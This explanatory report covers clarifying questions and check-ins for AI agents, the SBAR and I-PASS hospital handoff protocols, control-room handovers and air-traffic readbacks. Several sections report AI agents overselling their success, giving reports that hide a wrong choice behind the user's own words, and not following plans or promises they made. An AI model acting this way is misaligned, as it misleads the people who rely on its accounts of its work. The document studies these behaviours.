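The agent's copy of the program was correct at half past nine, but the agent could have discovered the speaker's withdrawal by rereading the original. Rereading a source takes an agent seconds, so a developer can have it do this just before it sends each message. This check will miss a change that nobody has recorded yet, such as a withdrawal the speaker has mentioned only to Tom.

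### How often agents ask and people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users interrupted about 5 percent of turns and experienced users about 9 percent, where a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops or the user interrupts it. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 percent for new users.

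Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is a poor measure of misunderstanding because people interrupt for different reasons. In 32 percent of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 percent, people wanted to change the requirements.

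When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some sensitivity to its own uncertainty. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

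*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that the agent asked more often than people interrupted. The two studies covered different users and may have counted questions differently, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical.

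After about another 46 percent of prompts, the developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. These responses don't necessarily indicate a misunderstanding, because a program can crash even when the agent knew exactly what the user wanted. Changes of mind were less common. Baumann and colleagues classified the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6 percent of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8 percent of the others.

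None of these rates measures how often the agent should have asked. To measure that, someone would have to find the turns where the agent guessed and check which guesses were wrong.

### When a question is worth asking

A question costs the person some attention and the agent some waiting time. It is worth asking when:

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of the question

Suppose answering a question takes Ines five minutes, including the time to return to her work. If a wrong guess would take her an hour to fix, the agent should ask whenever its chance of guessing wrong is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8 percent. If she could fix the mistake in ten minutes, it should ask only if that chance is above 50 percent. Questions become annoying when an agent asks about things it could have looked up, or about choices she can easily reverse.

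The timing of a question also matters. Ines could have answered in a moment at 9:05, but by 9:30 she was teaching, and an agent that waited for her reply would have lost the rest of the morning. The agent could ask every question it can foresee before she leaves. If another comes up later, it can carry on with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

Li and colleagues built their test on this arrangement. An agent receives an incomplete request based on one of the Upwork jobs and questions a client for as long as it likes. It then builds the software with no further help. A separate copy of the agent, starting from the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted, so the builder gets no hints from them.

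Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent for understanding and passing every test on 67 percent of projects. Models that understood more also tended to deliver more (a correlation of 0.89). A more capable model is likely to be better at both asking questions and writing software, so the correlation doesn't prove that better questions led to better software.

Even a score of 87.5 percent leaves a lot of room for divergence in a large project. Each project had about five questions, so if Astra had an independent 87.5 percent chance of understanding each point, it would understand all five in only about half the projects (0.875^5, or 51 percent). This is a rough estimate, because its misunderstandings may cluster in the harder projects and the score gives half credit for incomplete answers.

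It is easy to make a model ask more questions. When Shaikh and colleagues prompted a small open model to ask a question wherever a second model predicted trouble, its score on RIFTS rose to 54 percent, while the standard models averaged 23 percent. But the score measures only whether the model asked, not whether the answer then improved. Neither study measured whether the questions annoyed people, and the client in *SWE-Clar* is another AI agent, which can answer a tenth question as readily as the first.

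### Coming back to finished work

Ines returns at noon to a registration page, 46 sent invitations and a report that begins "I've set up registration and invited all the trainees". The report is true as the agent understood the job, but it repeats Ines's own words, so it would read the same whether the agent had used the right list or the wrong one. If the agent had written "I invited the 46 people on last year's list", Ines would have seen the problem at once.

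It is also hard for her to notice, because she has been thinking about her class since nine and may not remember exactly what she asked for. She has three hours of work to look through before her next class, so she may take a report that makes sense to her as proof that the agent understood the job.

Outright exaggeration by agents seems uncommon. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the Transluce Docent Team, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8 percent of the *SWE-chat* sessions. They also say agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that people usually catch errors only by inspecting the work. A report like the one Ines received would not count as overselling, because the agent did invite everyone on its list.

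People may inspect an agent's work less when the agent does more of it. Developers kept 65 percent of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, and 56 percent when they shared the writing. Sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything also introduced about three times as many security flaws per line as shared sessions. Baumann and colleagues note that a higher share of accepted code could mean either better work or less scrutiny. The higher rate of flaws makes less scrutiny more likely, though the projects may have differed in other ways.

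With little time, Ines should start with the decisions the agent made that she hadn't specified, then check whether there are 40 invitations, as she expected. She should also recall what she has learned or decided since nine. Otherwise, when she sees a full-day program, she may think the agent ignored a decision she never told it about.

### How often to check in

If Ines had checked at ten, she could have caught the wrong list before the invitations went out. But checking every five minutes would have left her no time to teach. A simple model shows how to balance these two losses. Let T be the number of hours between checks, c the loss from each check, Λ the number of relevant changes per hour, and L the loss from each hour that the agent works without knowing about a change.

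Checks cost c ÷ T per hour. A change is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so on average the agent works for T ÷ 2 hours before anyone tells it. The total cost per hour is therefore:

c ÷ T + Λ × L × T ÷ 2

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives:

T = √(2c ÷ (Λ × L))

Suppose a relevant change happens once every five hours (Λ = 0.2), a check takes five minutes, and each stale hour wastes 60 minutes of work. Then T is √(10 ÷ 12), or 0.91 hours (about 55 minutes). Checks and wasted work each take up about 5.5 minutes per hour, for a total of 11. These numbers are hypothetical, but T doesn't need to be exact, because checking twice or half as often raises the total only to about 13.7 minutes.

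The formula assumes that:

- changes arrive at random and at a steady rate;
- every check reveals all of them;
- the cost of a change grows in proportion to the time it goes unnoticed, and is the same for every change.

The last assumption fails for actions that can't be undone. The wrong list did no harm until the agent sent the invitations, and then it did a lot at once, so an agent that checks on a schedule still needs to stop just before such an action. The formula also covers only changes that someone has to discover by checking. It doesn't apply when Ines herself decides on two half-days, because she can message the agent immediately.

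The rate isn't steady either. A misunderstanding about the original request exists from the first minute, and most of the requirements added after the original request in the Upwork conversations came early. If Λ is 0.8 in the first hour, the best interval between checks drops to about 27 minutes. So it makes sense to check soon after the agent starts and less often once its early work looks right.

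So far, few coding runs last long enough for a schedule to matter. In *SWE-chat*, the typical Claude Code turn took about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than 55 minutes.

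## How structured handoff protocols work and how well

Ines could choose when to check on her agent, but a doctor coming on shift usually gets one conversation with the colleague who is leaving. Many hospitals try to make that conversation more reliable with a protocol, a fixed set of items that staff cover every time. SBAR and I-PASS are two of the best known.

### SBAR

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. It suits a message about a single problem, such as a nurse's call to the night doctor when Mrs. Lind's blood pressure falls at two in the morning:

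1. Situation: "Mrs. Lind's blood pressure has dropped." The doctor now knows what the call is about and can listen to the rest with that in mind.
2. Background: "She has a kidney infection and a weak heart, and fluid made her breathless yesterday afternoon." This gives him the history he missed.
3. Assessment: "I think the infection is getting worse." He might otherwise have to guess what the nurse makes of the numbers.
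4. Recommendation: "Please come now, and don't order fluid before you've seen her." He knows what she wants from him.

The captain in the flight simulator asked about "trouble" without saying why he wanted to know, so his question lacked the equivalent of an assessment.

Some other protocols cover only facts. Bishop and colleagues describe a review by Jediah Clark and colleagues (2019), which contrasts SBAR with PRAWNS, an air traffic control mnemonic for items such as the runway in use and the air pressure. Controllers can work out what those facts mean, but a doctor who has never met Mrs. Lind needs more help interpreting the facts about her.

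SBAR has no separate item for what might go wrong later or for the listener's reply. Those gaps matter more at a shift change, when the speaker is about to go home.

### I-PASS

Starmer and other pediatricians developed I-PASS for shift changes between residents. For every patient, the outgoing doctor covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and situation awareness and contingency plans, both in speech and in writing. The incoming doctor then supplies the fifth item, a synthesis of what they were told.

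| Item | Content | Loss it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | The incoming doctor has many patients and can't tell whom to worry about |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, the current assessment and the plan | The incoming doctor missed the events of the day |
| Action list | Tasks for the shift, or "nothing to do" | Each doctor thinks the other will do a task |
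| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | The plan exists only in the outgoing doctor's head |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor's own summary of what he has heard | The outgoing doctor takes silence for understanding |

In the main test of I-PASS, Starmer (2014) counted a contingency plan as present when the doctor either said what to do if something went wrong or said explicitly that they expected no problems. The second option is useful because, if the plan is left blank, the night doctor can't tell whether a colleague considered the risks and found none or never thought about them.

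A good plan has a trigger and an action. From "Keep an eye on her blood pressure", the night doctor knows when to worry but not what to do. "If it falls, call intensive care" includes both. Adding a reason helps the doctor if the situation differs slightly from what the colleague expected. But the chief residents saw on pediatric wards that a heading on a form isn't enough to ensure such a plan.

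The synthesis gives the outgoing doctor evidence that the incoming doctor has understood, while there's still time to correct a mistake. It could have helped Chang's interns, who often disagreed about what mattered most but still felt satisfied with the handoff.

Although a synthesis can't include a plan that the outgoing doctor never mentioned, it can reveal the omission if the incoming doctor says what he intends to do. Hearing "If her pressure drops, I'll give fluid" would immediately remind Mrs. Lind's day doctor that she had left something out.

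### Mrs. Lind's handoff, rewritten

The day doctor's original sheet read only "kidney infection, weak heart, IV antibiotics, cultures pending". An I-PASS version might read:

| Item | Handoff |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs close watching. She could get worse tonight. |
| Patient summary | 71, admitted with a kidney infection, weak heart, on an intravenous antibiotic. Her blood pressure fell at 2 p.m. We gave fluid and she became breathless. Comfortable since 4 p.m. |
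| Action list | Look up the blood culture at 10 p.m. The laboratory will phone me with a bad result, so don't wait for a call. |
| Contingency plans | If her blood pressure falls again, give no more fluid, because her heart can't cope with it. Ask intensive care to raise the pressure with drugs. If the culture shows that the antibiotic doesn't work, change it tonight. |

The night doctor then gives his synthesis, saying he'll check the culture at ten and, if her blood pressure drops, give a little fluid while he waits for intensive care. The day doctor corrects him and says she should get no fluid at all. The night doctor had taken "no more fluid" to mean "go easy on the fluid", which was a reasonable guess for a patient with a weak heart. If he had only nodded, neither doctor would have noticed the misunderstanding.

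This version still doesn't mention the ibuprofen on the drug chart, because the day doctor hasn't noticed that it's a problem. The night doctor needs to read the chart himself to catch it.

### Handoffs in control rooms

In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for ideas outside medicine. They listed 21 strategies and reviewed notes from 422 hours of observation in space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railroad dispatch center and an ambulance dispatch center in Toronto.

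Incoming staff in all four places checked the state of the system for themselves. Nuclear operators "walked the board", reviewing the control panels and alarms, and also read recent log entries before the briefing. The briefings were face to face, and both people raised topics. In 16 shuttle handoffs, there were 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Few studies count how often incoming staff challenge what they hear, though this count doesn't show how many errors they found.

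Mission control staff also told their replacements where they stood on possible changes of plan. One outgoing controller thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the shuttle's return to Earth. Knowing this, his successor could defend that position if someone reopened the question. The two shifts overlapped by an hour, so the outgoing controller could correct misunderstandings as they appeared.

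Everyone could see who was in charge. A railroad dispatcher took over by sitting in the dispatcher's seat and answering the audio system. An ambulance dispatcher called it "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before the outgoing person had handed over. If something critical was happening, the outgoing person kept responsibility until it was over. In one case, that meant staying in charge for several hours while engineers diagnosed a fault.

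SBAR and I-PASS have no item for the transfer of responsibility. Patterson and colleagues suggest that nurses could hand over a phone, a pager or a card representing the patient. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, a doctor proposed an electronic order that the new team would have to submit to show it has accepted the patient.

Patterson and colleagues saw 19 of the 21 strategies in at least one setting. The two they never saw were reading information back and covering topics in the same order every time, both central to I-PASS. This is weak evidence against either, because the observers had taken their notes for other purposes and could have missed things, and nobody tested whether any of the strategies worked. Control room staff also share displays that show the state of the system at a glance, so they have less to explain than doctors do.

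### The nine-hospital study

Starmer's 2014 study covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's programs in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then collected data again for six months at the same time of year. Research nurses searched the patients' records and gathered reports from staff. Two doctors who didn't know which period an incident came from decided whether it was an error and whether it had caused harm.

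Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, or 23 percent. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, or 30 percent. That is about one fewer injury for every 70 admissions. AHRQ PSNet's summary mistakenly gives 23 percent as the fall in injuries. Handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The results varied widely between hospitals:

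| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Clear change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | yes |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | yes |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | yes |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | yes |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | no |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | yes |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | no |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | no |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | yes |

Hospitals 1 and 3 had by far the highest initial error rates, and they account for much of the overall fall. At the other seven, the rate fell from 17.3 to 15.1, or 13 percent. This shows how much the average depends on those two hospitals, but 13 percent isn't a better estimate, because leaving out hospitals after seeing their results is arbitrary. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, including the three where errors didn't clearly fall.

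The kinds of error that fell are also a little puzzling. Diagnostic errors dropped from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which better handoffs could explain. Medication errors, about half the total, barely changed. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, and a handoff program seems unlikely to have eliminated them entirely. A change in how people recorded or classified those errors may have contributed.

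The study's main weakness is its lack of comparison hospitals. Anything else that made care safer over the same year would look like an effect of I-PASS. The research nurses also knew which period they were working in and could have searched less hard in the second. But if they had, medication errors and unpreventable injuries should also have fallen, and neither clearly did. I-PASS probably reduced errors in these hospitals, but 23 percent is an uncertain estimate of how much.

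Along with the mnemonic, the hospitals gave residents a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play and a computer course. Senior doctors learned to teach the method, watched handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals promoted it in a campaign with a logo and posters. Starmer can't tell which parts mattered, so a hospital that only prints the five items on a card may not get the same results.

### The 32-hospital study

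In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), Starmer, Spector and colleagues tried the program with adults as well as children, and in community hospitals as well as academic ones. From 2015 to 2017, experienced outside doctors coached each of the 32 hospitals through adopting it. At the end of a ward rotation, typically two to four weeks, residents reported how many patients had been harmed by a problematic handoff.

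Reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3 per resident per year, and reports of major harm from 1.7 to 0.9, both drops of about 47 percent. The share of observed handoffs that included a high-quality spoken contingency plan rose from 29 to 78 percent, and the share with a good synthesis rose from 31 to 83 percent.

These harm figures are weaker evidence than those from the nine hospitals, because nobody checked them against the patients' records. Residents knew their hospital had adopted I-PASS, and those who had just worked hard on their handoffs may have been less inclined to blame one for harm. Only 58.6 percent of residents answered the survey, according to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022). Residents can also report only the handoff problems they know about. If the night doctor had given Mrs. Lind fluid without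 learning of the plan, he would probably have blamed her heart rather than the handoff.

The study also has no comparison hospitals, and its 32 hospitals weren't typical. Starmer and colleagues chose them from 80 applicants, partly for institutional support and the strength of the local team. Six of the researchers hold equity in a company that helps hospitals adopt I-PASS, although they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analyzed the data.

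Christopher Landrigan, a co-founder of that company, says in *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* that harmful errors fall by 30 to 50 percent in almost any setting when hospitals implement the program effectively. The claim is hard to test because anyone can blame a hospital's lack of improvement on poor implementation.

### Do standard forms crowd out judgment?

Accreditation committees have adopted standard approaches to handoffs, including mnemonics that set the topics and their order (Ilan, 2012). Cohen, Hilligoss and Amaral argue in *A handoff is not a telegram* (2012) that reformers often mistake a handoff for one-way transmission, when two people are building an understanding of the patient together. For example, if the night doctor asks whether a patient's heart condition rules out even a small amount of fluid, the day doctor may have to think that through for the first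 time.

Handoffs also differ in purpose. Hilligoss and Cohen (2012), in *The Unappreciated Challenges of Between-Unit Handoffs*, point out that when an emergency department admits a patient to a ward, the two sides have to negotiate as well as exchange facts. A form designed for a shift change leaves little room for negotiation.

In *Clinical Handover as Craft, Not Checklist* (2026), Ambe, Brown and colleagues draw on two years of work with an emergency department. They accept that structure helps, especially for beginners, but object to hospitals judging handoffs by whether every item is present. A doctor can tick every box without being understood, or skip a category and still give the colleague exactly what she needs. After an accident, investigators may look for a missing item and blame it without asking what made the handoff difficult. Auditors have few better measures. Patterson and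 Wears concluded in 2010 that standardized, reliable tools for measuring handoffs were still elusive.

Supporters of I-PASS reply that the content can vary within the fixed structure. Harvard Medical School gives the example of a patient summary with different elements for intensive-care nurses and orthopedic surgeons. The synthesis step also requires the incoming doctor to speak. Some doctors want a template. One of the Stanford trainees wrote that their biggest problem was forgetting to mention things.

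Handoffs in the nine-hospital study took about as long with I-PASS as before, which is often counted in its favor. But residents covered more items in that time, so they must have spoken more efficiently or dropped something else. The study didn't measure which they did. If they dropped questions and discussion, that would support the critics.

The two sides are partly describing different situations. The trials tested I-PASS on residents at the end of a shift, who are inexperienced, tired and often handing over patients their colleague has never met. The critics mostly describe experienced staff and transfers between departments, where the trials offer little guidance. In Relias Media's *Researchers provide new template for more effective handoffs*, Robert Wears, Patterson's co-author, suggests a middle option, a short summary that both people look at while they talk and that can "just hit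 the high spots". He concedes that shared habits are harder to build in teaching hospitals, where residents come and go.

The evidence favors having residents use the structure. It gives much less support for scoring them on completeness, because at three of the nine hospitals handoffs became more complete but errors did not clearly fall.

### Handoffs drafted by AI

Language models can now draft a handoff from the patient's record. Bishop and colleagues summarize three clinical evaluations of AI-written notes and summaries. Hartman and colleagues (2024) compared a model's emergency-department notes with doctors' own and found that the model's notes could be useful but needed careful safety checks. In a study by Genes and colleagues (2025), emergency staff found omissions and mischaracterizations in AI summaries. R. J. Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that drafts saved time for nurses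 at several hospitals in Taiwan, who had to verify the text.

A model given only the record will miss whatever staff never entered, such as the day doctor's plan about fluid. Bishop and colleagues therefore tried combining system logs with the outgoing worker's report. Thirteen students played a ten-minute game in which they fetched medicines and carried messages for five patients, with a memory puzzle halfway through. They then had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game logged their movements and deliveries but not what the characters told them.

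The researchers' software broke the log and the report into simple statements and compared them. It marked each statement as confirmed, found in one source only, or contradicted, and removed any that were out of date, such as a patient's need for a medicine that the player had since delivered. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote a handoff from what remained. For comparison, the same model summarized the raw log and report directly. The researchers estimated how much effort a successor would waste by acting on each version's false statements:

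| Version | Median cost of misinformation |
|---|---|
| Log only, processed by the software | 0 |
| Log and player's report, compared first | 46 |
| Player's own report | 136 |
| Log and player's report, summarized directly | 180 |

The two versions that combined the sources saved a successor about the same amount of searching. Direct summaries contained more misinformation because they repeated the players' mistakes and added new ones. Comparing the sources before summarizing caught some of those mistakes, but the software couldn't check a player's memory of a conversation that the game hadn't logged.

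This advantage disappeared with a newer model. When GPT-5.6-terra summarized the raw material directly, its reports saved the most searching of any version and contained no more misinformation than those from the comparison method. The paper's discussion section still describes this question as untested, although the results section reports the test. A separate comparison step does record the source of each statement, but the finished handoffs didn't show these sources.

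The software also left out much of the players' advice, which made up about 35 percent of the clauses in their reports. One player, for example, recommended focusing on one patient at a time. A contingency plan is similar to this advice because it comes from the judgment of someone who was there. The model could sensibly draft the patient summary and list the pending results, while the doctor writes the contingency plan. But a doctor who receives a polished draft may be less likely to stop and ask what could go wrong.

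Ambe and colleagues would judge such tools by whether they help clinicians keep patients safe, rather than by how clean the records look. Bishop and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the tools help, because nobody took over any of the 13 games. It measured what the handoffs contained, and a successor might have spotted some of the false statements or overlooked some of the true ones.

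## Reading messages back to catch misunderstandings

In an I-PASS handoff, the incoming doctor summarizes the patient's whole case at once. Similarly, a pilot repeats each instruction from air traffic control (the readback), and the controller checks the repetition (the hearback). Hospitals also use this method, often calling it closed-loop communication.

### Three moves

This exchange is based on an example in Cardosi, Falzarano and Han (1998), in *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors*:

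1. Message: the controller tells a flight to descend to 11,000 feet.
2. Readback: the pilot replies "Roger, one zero thousand", which means 10,000 feet, and gives the flight's call sign.
3. Hearback: the controller notices the difference and repeats the correct altitude, which the pilot then reads back.

After giving an instruction, the controller has no evidence that the pilot has reached any rung of Clark's joint action ladder. The readback tests the first two rungs, attending and perceiving, because the pilot can't repeat an altitude without hearing one. It may also give some evidence of the third, understanding. The hearback tests whether the controller attended to the reply and heard it correctly. The controller can't check the fourth, acting, until the plane starts to descend.

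Repeating a message shows that the receiver heard the words, while restating it in other words shows how he interpreted them. Klein and colleagues think it is best for the receiver to say what he will do next, which gives evidence for all three lower rungs. The night doctor could have repeated "no more fluid" while still planning to give Mrs. Lind a little. The day doctor discovered this only because the night doctor described his plan.

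Even a readback that states the next action can be too vague to reveal a misunderstanding. Cardosi and colleagues describe an incident in which a busy controller told a pilot to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought the plane was turning from a heading of 310, but the pilot was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000, and the plane came too close to other traffic. If the pilot had said "descending to 270", the controller would have had a chance to stop him.

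### How often the loop fails

Several studies have counted readback errors on recordings of ordinary air traffic, including the exchanges that went well. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covers flights between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covers flights approaching or leaving busy airports. For *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) repeated the en route count with ten hours of recordings from 2016.

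| Recordings | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, 1993 study | 3,576 | 27 (0.8%) | 3 (11%) |
| Approach and departure, 1996 study | 9,409 | 81 (0.9%) | 32 (40%) |
| En route, 2016 recordings | 1,169 | 9 (0.8%) | 2 (22%) |

Wrong readbacks were consistently rare. The share that controllers missed is less certain, especially for 2016, when they missed two of nine, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 60 percent.

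In the approach study, controllers caught 49 errors in 48 hours of recordings, which shows that readbacks regularly expose errors in time to correct them. The study can't show how many accidents the practice prevents, because controllers might have noticed some of the errors later on radar and there was no comparison group of pilots who didn't read back.

Controllers missed 55 percent of the wrong headings that pilots read back and 21 percent of the wrong altitudes. One pilot, told to fly a heading of 310 and slow to 210 knots, read back "three ten on the speed, two ten on the heading", and the controller didn't notice. Since about 99 percent of readbacks are correct, controllers tend to hear what they expect. They also often plan their next instruction while they listen.

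Controllers may not reply to a correct readback, so a pilot can take silence as confirmation. Suppose a pilot thinks 10,000 and 11,000 feet are equally likely and reads back 10,000. If controllers miss 40 percent of wrong readbacks, silence lowers the chance that he is wrong only from 50 percent to 29 percent. Cardosi and colleagues therefore advise pilots who are in doubt to ask, instead of reading back a guess and relying on the controller to correct it.

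People make more errors when reading back long messages. In the 1993 study, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4 percent of the total but produced 26 percent of the wrong readbacks. Their error rate was about eight times that of shorter instructions, though this figure is based on only seven errors. Fast speech also causes problems. In a laboratory test cited in the 1998 report, pilots made a readback error or asked for a repeat on 5 percent of instructions spoken at 156 words a minute and 12 percent at 210.

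Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, found faults in about 71 percent of pilots' responses on en route recordings from 2006, but this doesn't mean that pilots misunderstood most instructions. Most of the faults were omissions, and only about 4 percent of responses contained a substituted or transposed item. That is still five times the rate in the 1993 study, but the later study's scoring was stricter. It treated each digit of a radio frequency as a separate piece of information, and some of the errors involved slang, such as "nineteen zip" for 119.0.

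Pilots seem to have become more thorough in their readbacks to approach control. In a separate study, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that the share of full readbacks rose from 60 percent in the 1996 study to more than 82 percent in 2004.

### When a correct readback doesn't help

Sometimes the controller says the wrong thing and the pilot repeats it accurately. One controller meant to assign a heading of 50 degrees but said 200, then missed the mistake when the pilot read it back. Of the 407 errors in the 1998 collection of incident reports, 18 percent were mostly of this kind. In another 25 percent, the pilot didn't read the instruction back. People report incidents voluntarily, usually when an error could have had consequences, so these shares don't show how common each problem is in ordinary traffic. A controller is more likely to catch a misspoken instruction by comparing the readback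 with the flight's written record than with his memory of what he said.

In other cases, the message and its readback are both correct, but the misunderstanding is about something else. On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided in fog on a runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. A KLM plane was ready to leave from one end of the runway while a Pan Am plane was still taxiing along it. The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which told them where to fly after takeoff but didn't give them permission to take off. The first officer read back the route, and by the time he added that they were "now at takeoff", the captain had already begun to accelerate.

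The controller thought the plane was in position and waiting. He said "OK", then told the crew to stand by for takeoff. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the overlap made both transmissions hard to hear in the KLM cockpit. The KLM flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was clear of the runway, but the captain said it was and continued.

The readback had confirmed the route, which wasn't in dispute. It couldn't test the crew's permission to take off, because the controller had never given any. The first officer described what the plane was doing, but his phrase could mean that it was waiting to take off or that it was already moving, and the controller's "OK" fit either meaning. Each side could therefore take the other's acknowledgment as confirming what it already believed.

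Spanish investigators concluded that the fundamental cause was the captain taking off without clearance, while the Dutch authorities put more weight on the misunderstanding. Aviation authorities later restricted the word "takeoff" to messages that give or cancel permission to take off. Controllers and pilots say "departure" in other messages, which removes the ambiguity that the readback failed to expose.

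### Telephoned results and trauma orders

Hospitals have tested readback on laboratory results given by telephone. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information*, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) had the people who took such calls repeat what they had heard. This exposed errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5 percent), counting only errors that someone noticed. If callers missed 40 percent of wrong readbacks, as the approach controllers did, the true rate would be closer to 6 percent. The study doesn't show how many of the 29 errors would have harmed a patient, but readback takes so little time that preventing a few harmful errors could justify it.

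In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) timed 387 spoken orders in recordings of 89 emergency treatments of injured children. Teams completed orders sooner when they closed the loop. The hazard ratio was 3.6, meaning that at any given moment, an order still waiting was 3.6 times as likely to be completed if the team had closed the loop.

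Closing the loop may not have caused all of that difference. A nurse who is free and standing next to the equipment can both answer and start immediately. If everyone is busy, an order may get neither a reply nor prompt action. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some teams to use closed loops and compare similar orders. They would also have to check whether the teams carried out the orders correctly, not just quickly.

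### Would reporting back have saved Gary's presentation?

Klein and colleagues doubt that reporting back would have helped here, or that it works well in general. They think Veronica would have told Gary which file she had sent only if she was already unsure, and in that case she would have asked him instead.

That argument is convincing when reporting back is optional, because a person who sees nothing to query has no reason to report. It is weaker when reporting back is routine, as it is for pilots, who read back instructions whether or not they feel unsure. If Veronica's office had a rule that people always name the files they send, she would have mentioned the slide file even if she had no doubt about what Gary meant.

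The rule would have to require a restatement. "I've sent Dave the presentation" repeats Gary's own word, which he and the speaker understood differently, so it wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding. "I've sent Dave the slides" uses a narrower word, which would give Gary a chance to notice that the slides weren't everything he meant.

A restatement can't reveal an assumption that doesn't affect what the receiver says. On the flight to Miami, the captain could have read back the old route perfectly, and the control center could have confirmed it, without either mentioning the storms.

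Routine restatements also take time, and people may stop listening to them. Someone who has to restate even trivial remarks will soon do it without thinking. It makes sense to require restatements when a mistake would be serious and the restatement would reveal a misunderstanding, as with an altitude, a drug dose or the list of files for a talk in Vienna.

### Software that listens for errors

Speech recognition software could help controllers check readbacks. It would transcribe the instruction and the readback, extract the call sign and numbers from each, and alert the controller if they differed. This could catch errors that a controller misses while planning the next instruction.

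Detecting wrong readbacks with software is difficult because real errors are rare. Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that the software detects 90 percent of wrong readbacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of correct ones. If 0.8 percent of readbacks are wrong, 10,000 readbacks will contain 80 errors. The software will flag 72 of them, along with 496 correct readbacks, so only 13 percent of its alarms will be real. If controllers already catch 60 percent of the errors without help, only about 29 of the 568 alarms will identify errors they would have missed. Controllers may start to ignore the alarms if they find that 19 out of 20 add nothing.

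For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.7 percent. To reach that rate, the software must transcribe accurately, accept "nineteen zip" as a correct frequency, and have a rule for omissions, which were present in about two-thirds of the responses that Prinzo and colleagues scored. A trial should therefore report the share of errors detected, the false alarms, and the errors controllers would otherwise have missed.

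The software could also compare each readback with the altitude the controller entered in the computer, which might reveal that the controller misspoke. This comparison would have missed the error in one of the 1998 incidents, where a controller gave one plane an altitude meant for another and also entered the wrong altitude.

Text messages can't be misheard, and the Federal Aviation Administration planned to introduce them for en route traffic at Kansas City in 2019. Lennertz and colleagues point out that a controller can still send the wrong instruction or a pilot misread one.

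### AI agents that restate the task

An AI agent can restate a request before starting work, and some coding agents write a plan and wait for the user to approve it. Neither step requires the agent to detect that something is unclear, as asking a clarifying question does. Ines's agent didn't detect any ambiguity, so it didn't ask which list of trainees she meant. If it had been required to submit a plan saying "I'll invite the 46 people on last year's list", she could have corrected it before she left to teach.

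An agent's restatement is less reliable than a pilot's readback for two reasons. A language model can produce a fluent plan and then not follow it. Khatua and colleagues similarly found that some of the agents they tested didn't do what they had promised their partners. The agent may also lose the approved plan when its software compacts the history. Approval of a plan is therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do two hours later, so the agent should restate any irreversible action just before taking it.

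The other difficulty is the hearback, because an agent can write a long plan in seconds but a person has to read it. In the approach study, trained controllers missed 40 percent of the wrong readbacks, even though each readback was short and came moments after they had spoken. That figure doesn't apply to people reading plans on a screen, but it gives little reason to expect them to spot one wrong assumption among 30 sensible steps.

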